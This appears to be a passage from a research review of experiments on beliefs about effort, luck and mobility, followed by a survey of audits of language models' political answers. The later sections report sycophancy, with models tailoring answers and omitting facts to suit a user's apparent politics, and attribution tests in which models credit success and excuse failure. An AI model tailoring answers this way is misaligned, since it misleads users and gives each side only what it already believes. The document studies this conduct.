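Randomly chosen respondents then watched two short animations, which the researchers presented as findings from recent academic studies. In one, they read that a poor child's chances of staying poor were "extremely large" and that very few poor children would ever become rich. In the other, they read that children from rich families were "extremely likely" to stay rich.

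The animations contained no figures because Alesina and colleagues wanted to shift everyone's beliefs in the same direction, using the same wording in every country. Real figures would have made some people more optimistic and others more pessimistic. The researchers acknowledge that the message may have moved some people's beliefs further from the truth.

This appears to have happened to the Americans. Those who did not see the animations were about right, on average, about a poor child's chance of staying in the poorest fifth. The animations raised that estimate by about 8 points, to roughly 40%. Americans also overestimated a poor child's chance of reaching the richest fifth, and the animations did not lower that estimate. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how gloomy messages affect people, but weaker evidence about the effects of accurate ones.

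Across the five countries, the animations raised respondents' estimate of the chance of staying in the poorest fifth by 9.7 percentage points. The share who agreed that everybody has a chance to succeed economically fell by 3 percentage points.

People's view of effort seems to have changed much less. For very hard-working poor children, the animations raised the share respondents expected to stay in the poorest fifth by 8.0 points, nearly as much as for poor children in general. Respondents therefore still thought hard work helped poor children escape the bottom about as much as before. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people work less when they expect less from working, so greater pessimism about poor children's prospects in general would not by itself reduce effort.

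One week later, the team surveyed 815 of the Americans again. The animations had initially raised these respondents' estimate of the chance of staying at the bottom by 9.3 points, and 5.7 points of that increase remained. The increase faded faster among right-wing respondents.

At first, though, the two sides had changed their estimates by similar amounts, 10.2 points on the left and 11.1 on the right. To see whether views on policy also changed, Alesina and colleagues combined nine measures, such as support for an estate tax and for spending on schools, into an index of support for redistribution. The animations raised the index by 0.05 standard deviations on the left and by less than 0.01 on the right. The increase on the right was indistinguishable from zero, as was the increase of 0.01 for the whole sample.

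Among left-wing respondents, the share who called unequal opportunities a very serious problem rose by about 10 percentage points. They also wanted to spend slightly more of the budget on education and health, but did not clearly change their preferred income tax rates or spending on the safety net.

Right-wing respondents had accepted the message about mobility, so disbelief can't explain why they didn't respond to it. Alesina and colleagues think the explanation is distrust of government. Nearly 60% of right-wing respondents thought that less government involvement was the better way to equalise opportunities, compared with about 20% on the left. Someone with that view can hear that poor children rarely rise and conclude that taxes should fall. After watching the animations, right-wing respondents were about 5 percentage points less likely to think that the government had the tools to help.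 That result is only just statistically significant, and it could be due to chance because the team tested many outcomes.

Suhay's account of American politics, in which people who don't blame the poor conclude that the nation should help, therefore seems to hold only if those people also think the government would do more good than harm.

### Perceived mobility and persistence at school

The psychologists Browman, Destin and colleagues studied whether pessimism about mobility discourages effort, which the political results don't show. In *Perceptions of Socioeconomic Mobility Influence Academic Persistence among Low Socioeconomic Status Students* (2017), they reasoned that students from poorer families have less reason to persist in school if they think nobody in their society moves up, because school is their main route upward. One correlational study and two experiments with high-school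 and university students supported this. Perceived mobility affected poorer students' motivation to persist but not richer students'.

This directly supports the prediction that bad news about mobility can discourage people, in this case those with the most to gain from school. However, Browman and colleagues compare the belief that mobility can occur with the belief that it generally doesn't, and American income records don't support the second belief. An assistant that gave only the chance of reaching the top, about 8%, might leave a poorer student with much the same impression as being told that mobility doesn't happen.

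People facing poor odds don't always persist less. *Economic inequality and academic perseverance* (2026) compares students in 73 countries using PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds. Greater inequality went with more perseverance, and in three of the four rounds of tests the link was stronger among students from poorer families. One possible reason is that school matters more to people who have few other ways to get ahead. The result suggests that poorer students can respond to poor odds by trying harder, but it doesn't refute the experiments, because inequality is not the same as low mobility and countries differ in many other ways.

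### Telling students what school pays

Better evidence on behaviour comes from the Dominican Republic, where *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (Jensen, 2010) followed 2,250 boys in their last year of compulsory school in 2001. Men aged 30 to 40 who had finished secondary school earned about 1,300 pesos a month (41%) more than those who had stopped after primary school. The boys' expectations implied a difference of only about 330 pesos (9%), and more than two fifths of the boys expected no difference.

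At randomly chosen schools, interviewers told the boys the real average earnings for each level of education and explained that these averages could not predict what any one boy would earn. Four to six months later, the perceived return had risen by about 370 pesos more among these boys than among the others. Over the next four years, they completed an average of 0.20 more years of school, though the data are reasonably consistent with anything from about 0.04 to 0.36 years. The share who finished secondary school rose by about 2 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

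About three quarters of the rise in the perceived return to secondary school came from boys lowering their estimates of what they would earn without it, and only a quarter from boys raising their estimates of what they would earn with it. Discouraging facts can evidently encourage effort if they show what people lose by not making it.

Believing that school pays did not always lead boys to stay in school much longer. Boys from the poorer half of households changed their expectations about as much as boys from the richer half, but they gained only 0.04 years of school, compared with 0.33 years for the richer boys. Jensen suggests that some families could not afford more school or borrow to pay for it. This is plausible, but the trial was not designed to compare the two groups, and on a rough calculation the difference between their gains falls just short of statistical significance.

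Fryer (2016), in *Information, Non-Financial Incentives, and Student Achievement*, ran an experiment with 1,907 sixth- and seventh-grade pupils in Oklahoma City. One randomly chosen group received free mobile phones and a daily text message about how education relates to earnings, unemployment and prison. Another group received phones and could earn credit by reading books. A third received the texts and could earn the credit. A control group received nothing.

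The texts changed what pupils knew but had no clear effect on attendance or state test scores. Pupils who received texts and reading rewards were about 17 percentage points more likely than the control group to know how much more often high-school dropouts go to prison than graduates do. In the texts-only group, an index of self-reported effort rose by 0.01 standard deviations, and the data rule out a change much larger than 0.1 in either direction.

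Four years later, pupils from the texts-only group who took the ACT, a college entrance exam, scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than those from the control group. The information probably did not cause this. The group with phones and reading rewards but no texts scored 0.10 higher, though that gain was not quite statistically significant, and all three groups that received free phones made almost identical gains in English.

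Fryer suggests that the pupils may not have known how to turn effort into better results, or may have given too little weight to distant rewards, which resembles the weak willpower in Bénabou and Tirole's model. A third possibility is that extra effort brings larger gains in poorer countries, where fewer children stay at school. Fryer cites a trial in Madagascar in which Nguyen told parents and pupils what people with different levels of schooling earned. Test scores rose by 0.20 standard deviations overall and by 0.37 among those who had underestimated the return to schooling.

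The Dominican boys were far too pessimistic about the return to schooling, so accurate information gave them a reason to stay at school. The same kind of information could discourage people who overestimate the return. Neither Jensen's result nor Nguyen's shows what would happen if an assistant corrected an overly optimistic belief, the case that worries people who want to protect the belief in effort.

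### Growth-mindset trials

The largest body of experiments on belief and effort concerns growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their intellectual abilities. The psychologist Carol Dweck, who developed the theory, argues that students with this belief take on harder work and give up less easily. Growth mindset is not quite the same as believing that effort pays, because a student could think that study makes people cleverer but that good jobs go to people with connections.

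In *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement*, Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues (2019) tested a short online programme in a nationally representative sample of American high schools. In two sessions totalling less than an hour, ninth-grade students (aged 14 or 15) read that the brain grows stronger with hard learning, as a muscle does with exercise. They then explained the idea to an imagined future student who was struggling.

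The trial focused on 6,320 students in 65 schools with earlier grades at or below their school's median. By the end of the school year, students who took the programme had grades 0.10 points higher on a four-point scale, or 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that it reduced the share with an average below 2.0, roughly a C, from 46% to 41%. The evidence for this small effect is unusually strong because the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and a professional research company recruited the schools.

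The programme changed students' beliefs by similar amounts across schools, but Yeager and colleagues found that it raised grades more where students who had not taken it tended to choose difficult mathematics problems. Among schools with low or average results, it raised grades by 0.18 points in the quarter where students were most willing to choose such problems. A new belief seems to help students more when their classmates also take on hard work.

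Other researchers doubt that such programmes work at all. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022), in *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement*, pooled 63 studies with 97,672 students and found an average gain of 0.05 standard deviations. This gain was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for publication bias, and it was 0.02 in the six best studies. Researchers with a financial interest in positive results had published larger effects than other researchers did.

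Macnamara and Burgoyne also question whether the belief explains the gains that appear. In the 13 studies that confirmed that students' mindsets had changed, the average effect was 0.04 and not significant. Growth-mindset programmes usually also urge students to work harder, so any improvement could come from the encouragement alone. In earlier research with Hambrick, Macnamara and Burgoyne found that students with a growth mindset were slightly less resilient after failure, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The correlation was weak, but it suggests that a belief that helps people begin something difficult may not help them when it goes badly.

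A rival analysis by Burnette and colleagues was more favourable. *Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement across seventy-three PISA countries* reports that they found an average gain of 0.14 across 53 samples, with larger effects among groups such as students at risk of failing. They expected the effects of future programmes to range from a loss of 0.08 to a gain of 0.35.

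Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*, objected to treating whether such interventions work as a yes-or-no question, since a programme may help some students and not others. The team, four of whose six members had also worked on the national trial, reanalysed Macnamara and Burgoyne's data and found positive effects. Macnamara and Burgoyne (2024) replied that Tipton and colleagues had also changed effect sizes, classifications and the choice of studies, often without explaining why.

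The averages conflict less than the dispute over them suggests. If a programme raised the grades of the lower-achieving half of students by 0.11 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be about 0.055, close to Macnamara and Burgoyne's overall figure. They did not find that the effect reliably differed between kinds of students, so this explanation is possible but not established. The national trial still gives good reason to expect a small benefit for struggling students in a programme like the one it tested, but large claims about growth mindset have little support.

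### Who takes credit for luck

Sandel's worry about winners and losers is harder to test, because success in real life usually mixes luck with work. Fehr and Vollmann (2022), in *Misperceiving Economic Success*, created a contest in which luck almost entirely decided who won. American online workers spent three minutes retyping strings of random letters. Some of them, chosen at random, got strings of five letters and the rest got strings of 15. The researchers then paired each worker on the easy task with one on the hard task, and whoever had retyped more strings won $2. The workers knew that chance decided who got an easy task and who got a hard one, but no one told them which they had.

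Losers judged that luck and effort had mattered about equally. Winning raised people's belief in the role of effort by 16 percentage points. This fits Piketty's theory that people's fortunes shape their view of effort, and suggests that people misread the evidence in their own favour. Winning had the same effect on liberals as on conservatives.

Each worker then chose how much of the $2 to share equally within the pair. Sharing half, for example, would leave the winner with $1.50 and the loser with $0.50. The winners' choices left twice as much inequality as the losers' choices. Fehr and Vollmann conclude that belief in effort makes people accept inequality. Their calculation assumes that winning affected the choice only by changing that belief, but winners were also deciding what to do with their own money. Winners gave up more than purely selfish people would have, but self-interest may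 still explain part of the result.

The workers could also pay to find out how hard their task had been. About half would not give up even one cent for the information, and winners were willing to pay less than losers. Some workers may have preferred to keep the money, but that wouldn't explain the difference between winners and losers. Avoiding information that might contradict a flattering belief resembles the deliberate forgetting in Bénabou and Tirole's model. Liberals were no keener than conservatives to learn about their luck, though those who did pay were more likely to change how they shared the money.

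This supports half of Sandel's argument. Winners took too much credit, but losers did not mainly blame themselves, and they judged the contest more accurately than winners did. Claiming credit for a win also does not show that the winner despises the loser. The contest was three minutes of typing for $2, and people may find it harder to dismiss losing a job or failing at school as bad luck.

### How large the effects are and how long they last

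The experiments changed different beliefs and followed people for very different periods:

| Experiment | Effect on belief | Effect on attitudes or behaviour | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alesina and colleagues | Estimated chance of a poor child staying at the bottom up 9.7 points | Support for redistribution up 0.05 standard deviations on the left, no clear change on the right | One week, for beliefs about mobility |
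| Jensen | Perceived return to secondary school up about 370 pesos a month | 0.20 more years of school | Four years |
| Fryer | Better knowledge of how education relates to later life | No clear change in effort, attendance or state test scores | Four years, for exam scores |
| Yeager and colleagues | Belief in fixed ability down 0.33 standard deviations | Grades of lower-achieving students up 0.11 standard deviations | End of the school year |
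| Fehr and Vollmann | Winners' belief in effort up 16 points | Winners accepted twice as much inequality as losers | Same session |

Experiments by Browman and colleagues support the prediction that bad news about mobility reduces motivation, but only for poorer students. The trials with the best measures of behaviour tested encouraging messages. If an equally strong discouraging message did as much harm as these did good, it might lower a struggling student's grades by about a tenth of a grade point, or shorten a Dominican boy's schooling by a fifth of a year. The harm could be larger or smaller, because people may not respond equally to good and bad news. Even small effects could matter if an assistant gave the same discouraging answer to millions of people.

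Pessimism about mobility increased demand for redistribution only among people on the left, and the effect was small. People who think the state already redistributes too much will see this increase as a harm, while others will see voters responding sensibly to unequal opportunities.

None of these experiments measured social cohesion. The closest result is on political division. Left-wing and right-wing respondents who had not seen the animations differed by about 0.34 on the redistribution index, and the animations widened that gap by about 0.05, or roughly an eighth. But people can disagree more about taxes and still trust their neighbours and accept election results.

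## Survey questions about effort and luck put to language models

Any effect an assistant has on people's beliefs about effort depends on what it tells them. One way to find out what it says is to ask the language model that writes its replies the same questions pollsters ask people. Researchers have done this with large sets of political questions but have seldom reported the models' answers about effort and luck.

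### How a questionnaire audit works

In a questionnaire audit, a researcher shows a model a fixed question with lettered answers and asks for one letter. Some researchers record the letter. Others look at the probability the model gives each letter before it replies. If a model gives 60% to A, 30% to B and 10% to everything else, they rescale the first two to 67% and 33% and treat those as its answer. They then compare the result with the answers of human groups, such as Democrats and Republicans.

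In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to Pew questions with those of American demographic groups. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) credit them with the standard method in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. Santurkar's team found that models trained on human feedback leaned towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes, according to *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026). Also in 2023, Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries, using questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls.

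To see how the comparison works, suppose that Americans answered a question about whether most people can get ahead through hard work like this (the figures are invented):

| | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Republicans | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% |

If a model picks "somewhat agree", its answer is on average 0.9 steps from the Democrats' answers and 0.65 from the Republicans', so the audit counts it as closer to Republicans. If it picks "somewhat disagree", the distances are 0.7 and 1.25, so the audit counts it as closer to Democrats. One step between two mild answers can therefore change which party the audit counts the model as closer to on a question.

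An answer's closeness to a party's views also doesn't show whether it is accurate. Liberals and conservatives guess different rates of mobility, and a model that gave the rate in the tax records would still be closer to one side's guess.

### The hard-work question itself

Studies of language models have used the World Values Survey question on hard work and luck, but published answers from a model are hard to find. *Synthetic social data* (2025) includes it among several questions about economic views. Howard and colleagues had three models sort the survey's questions by moral theme rather than answer them.

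*Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (2023) comes closest to an answer. It asked an early version of ChatGPT how the average American would respond to the statement "Persistent efforts are the surest way to results". ChatGPT chose "strongly agree" and cited the American Dream, then added that some Americans also recognise privilege, luck and systemic barriers. Because this response describes public opinion, it doesn't show what ChatGPT would have told someone who asked whether persistence works.

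### The same questions from different askers

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, April 2026) shows that a model's answers depend heavily on who seems to be asking. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's apparent beliefs or wishes. Törnberg and Schimmel tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of questions: the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz; 25 questions from Pew's political typology quiz; and about 1,550 questions that Pew had asked Americans between 2017 and 2021.

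The six models were first asked every question without being told who was asking, and all of them leaned left on all three sets. On 57 to 63% of the Pew survey questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'.

Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, along with the two quizzes, and put a sentence about the asker in front of each one. The question and the answer options stayed the same. One version began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Both stages together produced 30,990 responses. The results for the 500 divisive questions were:

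| Stated identity of the asker | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of each model's result with no identity |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

For a conservative Republican, the share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest, ending up closer to Democrats on 14 or 15% of questions. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models crossed from the left half to the right. GPT-4o also moved right but stayed in the left half.

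The progressive identity had much less effect. Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that, in average distance, the models moved about eight times as far towards a conservative asker as towards a progressive one. The exact ratio means little, because the movement towards progressives was close to zero and disappeared when they averaged four runs of the test. The difference is smaller when counting questions instead of distance, since the progressive identity still moved 10 to 17% of the questions to the Democrats' side. The models also had less room to move left because they started there.

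The paper reports only totals for each set of questions, so it doesn't show how models answered the one about hard work, although the researchers have released their data. The Political Compass Test has no item on whether hard work leads to success. It includes the statement "Some people are naturally unlucky", but Törnberg and Schimmel classified it as non-political, so a model's answer to it doesn't affect the model's score.

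### An imagined auditor, or a real lean?

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that even the default answers are partly a response to an imagined asker. For the 30 most divisive questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no identity given, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11%. They named the Democrats' answer 87% of the time when the asker was a progressive and 19% when the asker was a conservative. In a separate test, the models described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or similar person in 94% of their descriptions, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. On this reading, audits partly measure how models answer academics, whom people often assume to be left-wing.

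This evidence is weaker than it looks. The models also rated the imagined asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and the average was 3.9, close to the midpoint. It isn't obvious why someone near the middle would so often want the Democrats' answer. The models may have attributed to the asker whatever answer they were about to give.

Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for a conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. They think a model with fixed political views would have resisted. But a model that starts further left has further to move. With only six models, a correlation of 0.80 also falls just short of statistical significance.

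Another possibility is that the models took "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. It is a less likely explanation for the smaller shift to the right when the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, because that claim doesn't sound like a request to play a part.

Whatever causes the default lean, someone who never mentions politics would probably get something close to the default answers. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing homework or a retiree, the answers moved on average less than a tenth as far as they did for a conservative Republican. The design of the Political Compass Test can't explain the lean either, because agreement counts as right-wing on 36 of its statements and left-wing on only 20, so a model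 that tended to agree with everything would score slightly to the right. Rozado's *New results of state of the art LLMs* also found a left-of-centre lean on four political tests, although Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was closer to the centre.

The same model will probably give liberals and conservatives different answers about effort, because the two groups answer polls about hard work very differently and the models' answers shifted most on the questions that most divided the parties. A model might tell a conservative that most people who work hard can get ahead, and tell a progressive that hard work guarantees nothing. Both statements can be true, as they were in the worked example, so checking each answer for errors wouldn't reveal that each reader got only the part of the evidence they already accepted.

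A model can tailor its answer without being sycophantic, since a student considering evening classes and someone arguing about welfare need answers to different questions. But the return to effort doesn't depend on how the student votes, so changing the estimate to match the student's vote would be sycophantic.

### Labels and stated opinions

Multiple-choice tests might exaggerate the problem if models are more careful when writing full replies. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with 13 models and 450 policy dilemmas, some of them about the economy and welfare. Each model read a short, neutral news item and wrote an opinion on it in up to 200 words. Some prompts also included the user's opinion, a description of the user based on one of the nine groups in Pew's 2021 political typology, or both. Three AI models then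 scored each reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

All 13 models shifted towards the politics that the description implied, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, moved up to 9 points right for right-wing groups and up to 7 points left for left-wing ones. Progressive users can therefore move a model's answers, at least when the model starts from a neutral news item and isn't already near the left end of the scale.

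The models that responded most to a user's label tended to respond least to the user's stated opinion. Llama 3.3 70B's replies differed by 10.3 points between users who argued for the right and users who argued for the left, but by only 4.6 points between right-wing and left-wing labels. Kimi K2.5 tended to move against the user's stated opinion. When a user from the group that Pew calls Committed Conservatives argued for the left-wing side, Kimi still moved 6.9 points to the right. A test that used only stated opinions would have rated Kimi as resistant to sycophancy.

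Sizeable minorities of most right-wing groups in Pew's 2026 typology call the economic system unfair, so a person's political label is a poor guide to what they think about the economy. A model that relied on such labels to tailor its answers to please people would get many of their views wrong.

Fu and colleagues' judges also found that 9% of replies left out one side's facts or arguments when the model knew nothing about the user. The share rose to 20% with a label, 28% with an opinion and 39% with both. An assistant would make the same kind of omission if it described the return to effort to a conservative and left out family background.

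The direction of these shifts is more certain than their size. When people rated 100 of the replies, their scores correlated only 0.63 with the AI judges' scores. The instructions also encouraged tailoring by telling the model that it was providing an analysis for a user with the background described. Real users rarely supply a profile like that, though Fu and colleagues note that developers increasingly encourage people to share personal details to get more tailored help.

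### Explaining one person's success or failure

People also ask assistants to explain particular cases, such as why a colleague won a promotion or why they themselves failed an exam. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) used about 140,000 prompts to test how models explain such outcomes. A typical prompt described someone called Wei, identified as Chinese, who had won a national mathematics competition. The model had to choose one of four causes: effort, ability, an easy task or good luck. For failures, the choices were low effort, low ability, a difficult task or bad luck.

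Psychologists call effort and ability internal causes, because they belong to the person, and task difficulty and luck external ones. Raj and colleagues used the probabilities that the model gave to the four answers to calculate

d = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck)

The score d is the share a model assigns to internal causes (effort and ability) minus the share it assigns to external ones (difficulty and luck). It runs from −1, when the model assigns everything to external causes, to +1, when it assigns everything to internal ones. A model that assigns 50% to effort, 20% to ability, 20% to difficulty and 10% to luck scores 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. It would get the same score if the shares for effort and ability were swapped, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model assigns a large share to effort. Rawls counted talent as luck, so he would have grouped ability with the external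 causes.

Raj and colleagues report that the models tended to attribute success to effort or ability and failure to external causes. If assistants did this generally, they would tell successful people that they had earned their success and unsuccessful people that their failure wasn't their fault, which would please both groups.

However, the three models tested differed a lot. Aya Expanse 8B tended to attribute both success and failure to difficulty and luck, while Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B cited effort most. In a separate comparison of three sizes of Llama model, the smallest was more likely to give external causes for failure than for success, while the 70B version was more likely to give them for success.

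The scores also varied with the person's gender, race, religion and nationality. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women got more internal explanations than men from the same groups, and the models often blamed the failures of Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people on the people themselves. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are more mixed. When the prompt described two people, for example, the models tended to blame white people's failures on internal causes. Many of the significance tests also check only whether a group's score differs from zero, not whether two groups' scores differ.

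All three models put more of the blame on a person when both people in the prompt had failed than when that person had failed alone. This is one of the stranger results, because two failures are, if anything, better evidence that the task was hard.

These models are small by current standards, with 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and they predate the assistants most people now use. The explanations changed with size even within the Llama family, so the results are a poor guide to how a much larger model would explain someone's success.

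The prompts also have no correct answer. The description of Wei doesn't show how hard Wei worked, and in a contest like the one Frank simulated, the winner usually needed ability, effort and luck. The most accurate reply would be that nobody can tell from the information given, but the model couldn't choose it.

### What a forced choice hides

This criticism applies to questionnaire audits generally. Röttger and colleagues argued in 2024 that forcing models to choose from a list misrepresents them, and found that their answers to political questionnaires change with the wording and framing. Rozado's Manhattan Institute report, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, adds that political tests have their own biases.

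Some models' answers may hardly depend on the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey, such as whether a person had given birth in the past year. Most of the models were biased towards the answer labelled A, and the rest were biased against it. When the researchers shuffled the answers to cancel out this bias, the models tended to spread their choices almost evenly, as if picking at random.

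Random answers can look like political opinions. In The Argument's poll, about half of the liberals and three quarters of the conservatives expected hard work to get them ahead. A model that agreed or disagreed at random with equal probability would match the liberals almost exactly, and an audit could report that it shared their doubts about hard work.

A preference for certain answer letters can't explain most of what Törnberg and Schimmel found. The answer options kept the same order whoever was asking, so a preference for A wouldn't make a model answer Republicans differently. When the researchers repeated the questions, the models usually gave the same letter. The models in the earlier study were also older, and a census question about giving birth has no sensible answer for software. The criticism weakens claims about a model's default views more, because a letter preference could affect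 those scores.

Audits can also miss replies that don't fit the options. Törnberg and Schimmel excluded the 5 to 7% of responses that they couldn't read as one of the listed answers. But when Howard and colleagues asked models to guess the values of people in photographs, Gemma 4 31B refused more than 90% of the time. A score based only on the remaining answers would describe a small and probably unusual part of that model's behaviour.

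Survey questions about effort often leave out the best answer. Pew's two statements about hard work aren't opposites, so a well-informed model could accept both. It would still have to choose one option, and the audit would record that choice as its political view.

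## Tests of the answers assistants write and of their effect on readers

An assistant answering in its own words can say things that a pollster's options leave out, but its answer is harder to score than a multiple-choice one because someone has to decide what makes one answer better than another. Some researchers ask readers on opposing sides what they think of the answer. Others have a second AI model grade it, and others measure whether it changes people's minds, but few check whether it is true.

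### Answers that both sides approve of

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, judge an answer on a disputed issue by how much people on each side approve of it. Readers say how strongly they agree with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers convert these replies to scores from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree) and average the scores for each side.

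The neutral answer, on this definition, is the one with maximum equal approval. To find it, first drop every answer that some other answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. (Economists call the remaining answers the Pareto frontier.) Then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. Suppose three answers to a question about hard work get these invented scores:

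| | Stresses effort only | Covers effort and family background | Declines to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Liberals | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The refusal has no gap in approval, but it is ruled out because both sides prefer the answer that covers effort and family background. The answer about effort alone remains an option because conservatives like it best. But its gap is 0.25 and the fuller answer's is 0.02, so the fuller answer has maximum equal approval.

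Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, the minimum wage and taxes on the wealthy. They collected ten questions on each issue, ranging from neutral to angry on either side, and adapted nearly all of them from Reddit posts. Five models answered every question in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer, with a short paragraph for each view and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

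The 7,434 participants each stated their own position on four of the issues, then read one answer on each without knowing which model had written it. These are the average approval scores:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
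| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People liked an argument for their own side best, but their approval of the balanced answer was on average less than 10% lower. The balanced answer had maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. All the default answers except Grok's were clearly more popular with liberals. Grok's were almost equally popular with both sides, but both liked the balanced answer more, so equal approval alone is a weak standard.

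Balanced answers lowered approval more on some issues than on others. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion and liberals' by 14% on police funding. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Yet fairness ratings fell by no more than 2% on average, so people seem able to recognise a fair answer even when they would prefer an argument for their own side.

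Approval was also lower when the question was politically or emotionally charged. A user who has just argued with a relative about welfare may well ask such a question, so a test with only calm questions could overestimate how well an assistant would satisfy that user.

Stray and colleagues grouped people by their position on each issue instead of by party. This grouping would suit questions about effort, because party is a poor predictor of people's views of the economy.

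### When approval and accuracy differ

All 20 issues are about values. Stray and colleagues deliberately asked, for example, whether people favour carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing. None of the issues concerns mobility or whether effort pays, and most of what people want to know about those topics is factual. Participants rated seven statements about fairness, trust and similar qualities, but none about whether the answer was true.

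An answer about effort could therefore win approval from both conservatives and liberals and still be wrong throughout. Suppose one paragraph says that anyone who works hard will get rich, and the next says that working harder never raises anyone's income. Many conservatives might recognise their view in the first paragraph and many liberals theirs in the second, although the evidence supports neither claim.

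Stray and colleagues hope that their criterion will favour accurate answers anyway, because readers will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They leave testing this to future research. The criterion could work for errors that favour one side, since a conservative would probably notice a claim that effort is useless. It would work less well for mistakes that both sides accept. Americans on average overestimate a poor child's chance of reaching the richest fifth, so many readers would accept an answer that did the same.

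The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and judge which way they leaned. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Respondents rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Stanford's business school reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning.

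Slant ratings and approval ratings measure different things. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal may show no slant and still satisfy nobody. Slant ratings also depend on what readers consider neutral. An answer that put a poor child's chance of reaching the top at 8%, a figure taken directly from tax records, might look left-leaning to a reader who thought the chance was 20%. Westwood and colleagues caution in *Measuring perceived slant* that perceived slant is only one of several criteria that companies and policymakers may want to use.

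When the researchers also told models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and people saw them as more neutral, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Ambivalence suits a question about what taxes ought to be, but it would mislead readers about whether parents' income predicts children's income, because the records clearly show that it does.

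### Mirrored requests about hard work and luck

Developers can't survey thousands of people every time they change a model, so they often use another model to grade its answers. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, released a test of even-handedness, meaning whether a model answers opposing political requests with equal quality, depth and willingness. *Can AI Describe Your Politics Better Than You Can?* (Harvey, 2025) describes one pair of prompts, the first for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the second for an argument that the law weakens it.

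The test has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The grading models check whether both replies are equally detailed and engaged. They also check whether the replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses. Harvey reports these scores, with a dash where the article gives none:

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledging opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
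| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

The two columns can differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always treated both requests similarly, but it acknowledged opposing views much less often. A model can write an equally strong case for each of two users without mentioning the other case in either answer.

Here is a mirrored pair for the subject of effort:

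- "Explain why hard work matters more than luck in deciding who gets rich."
- "Explain why luck matters more than hard work in deciding who gets rich."

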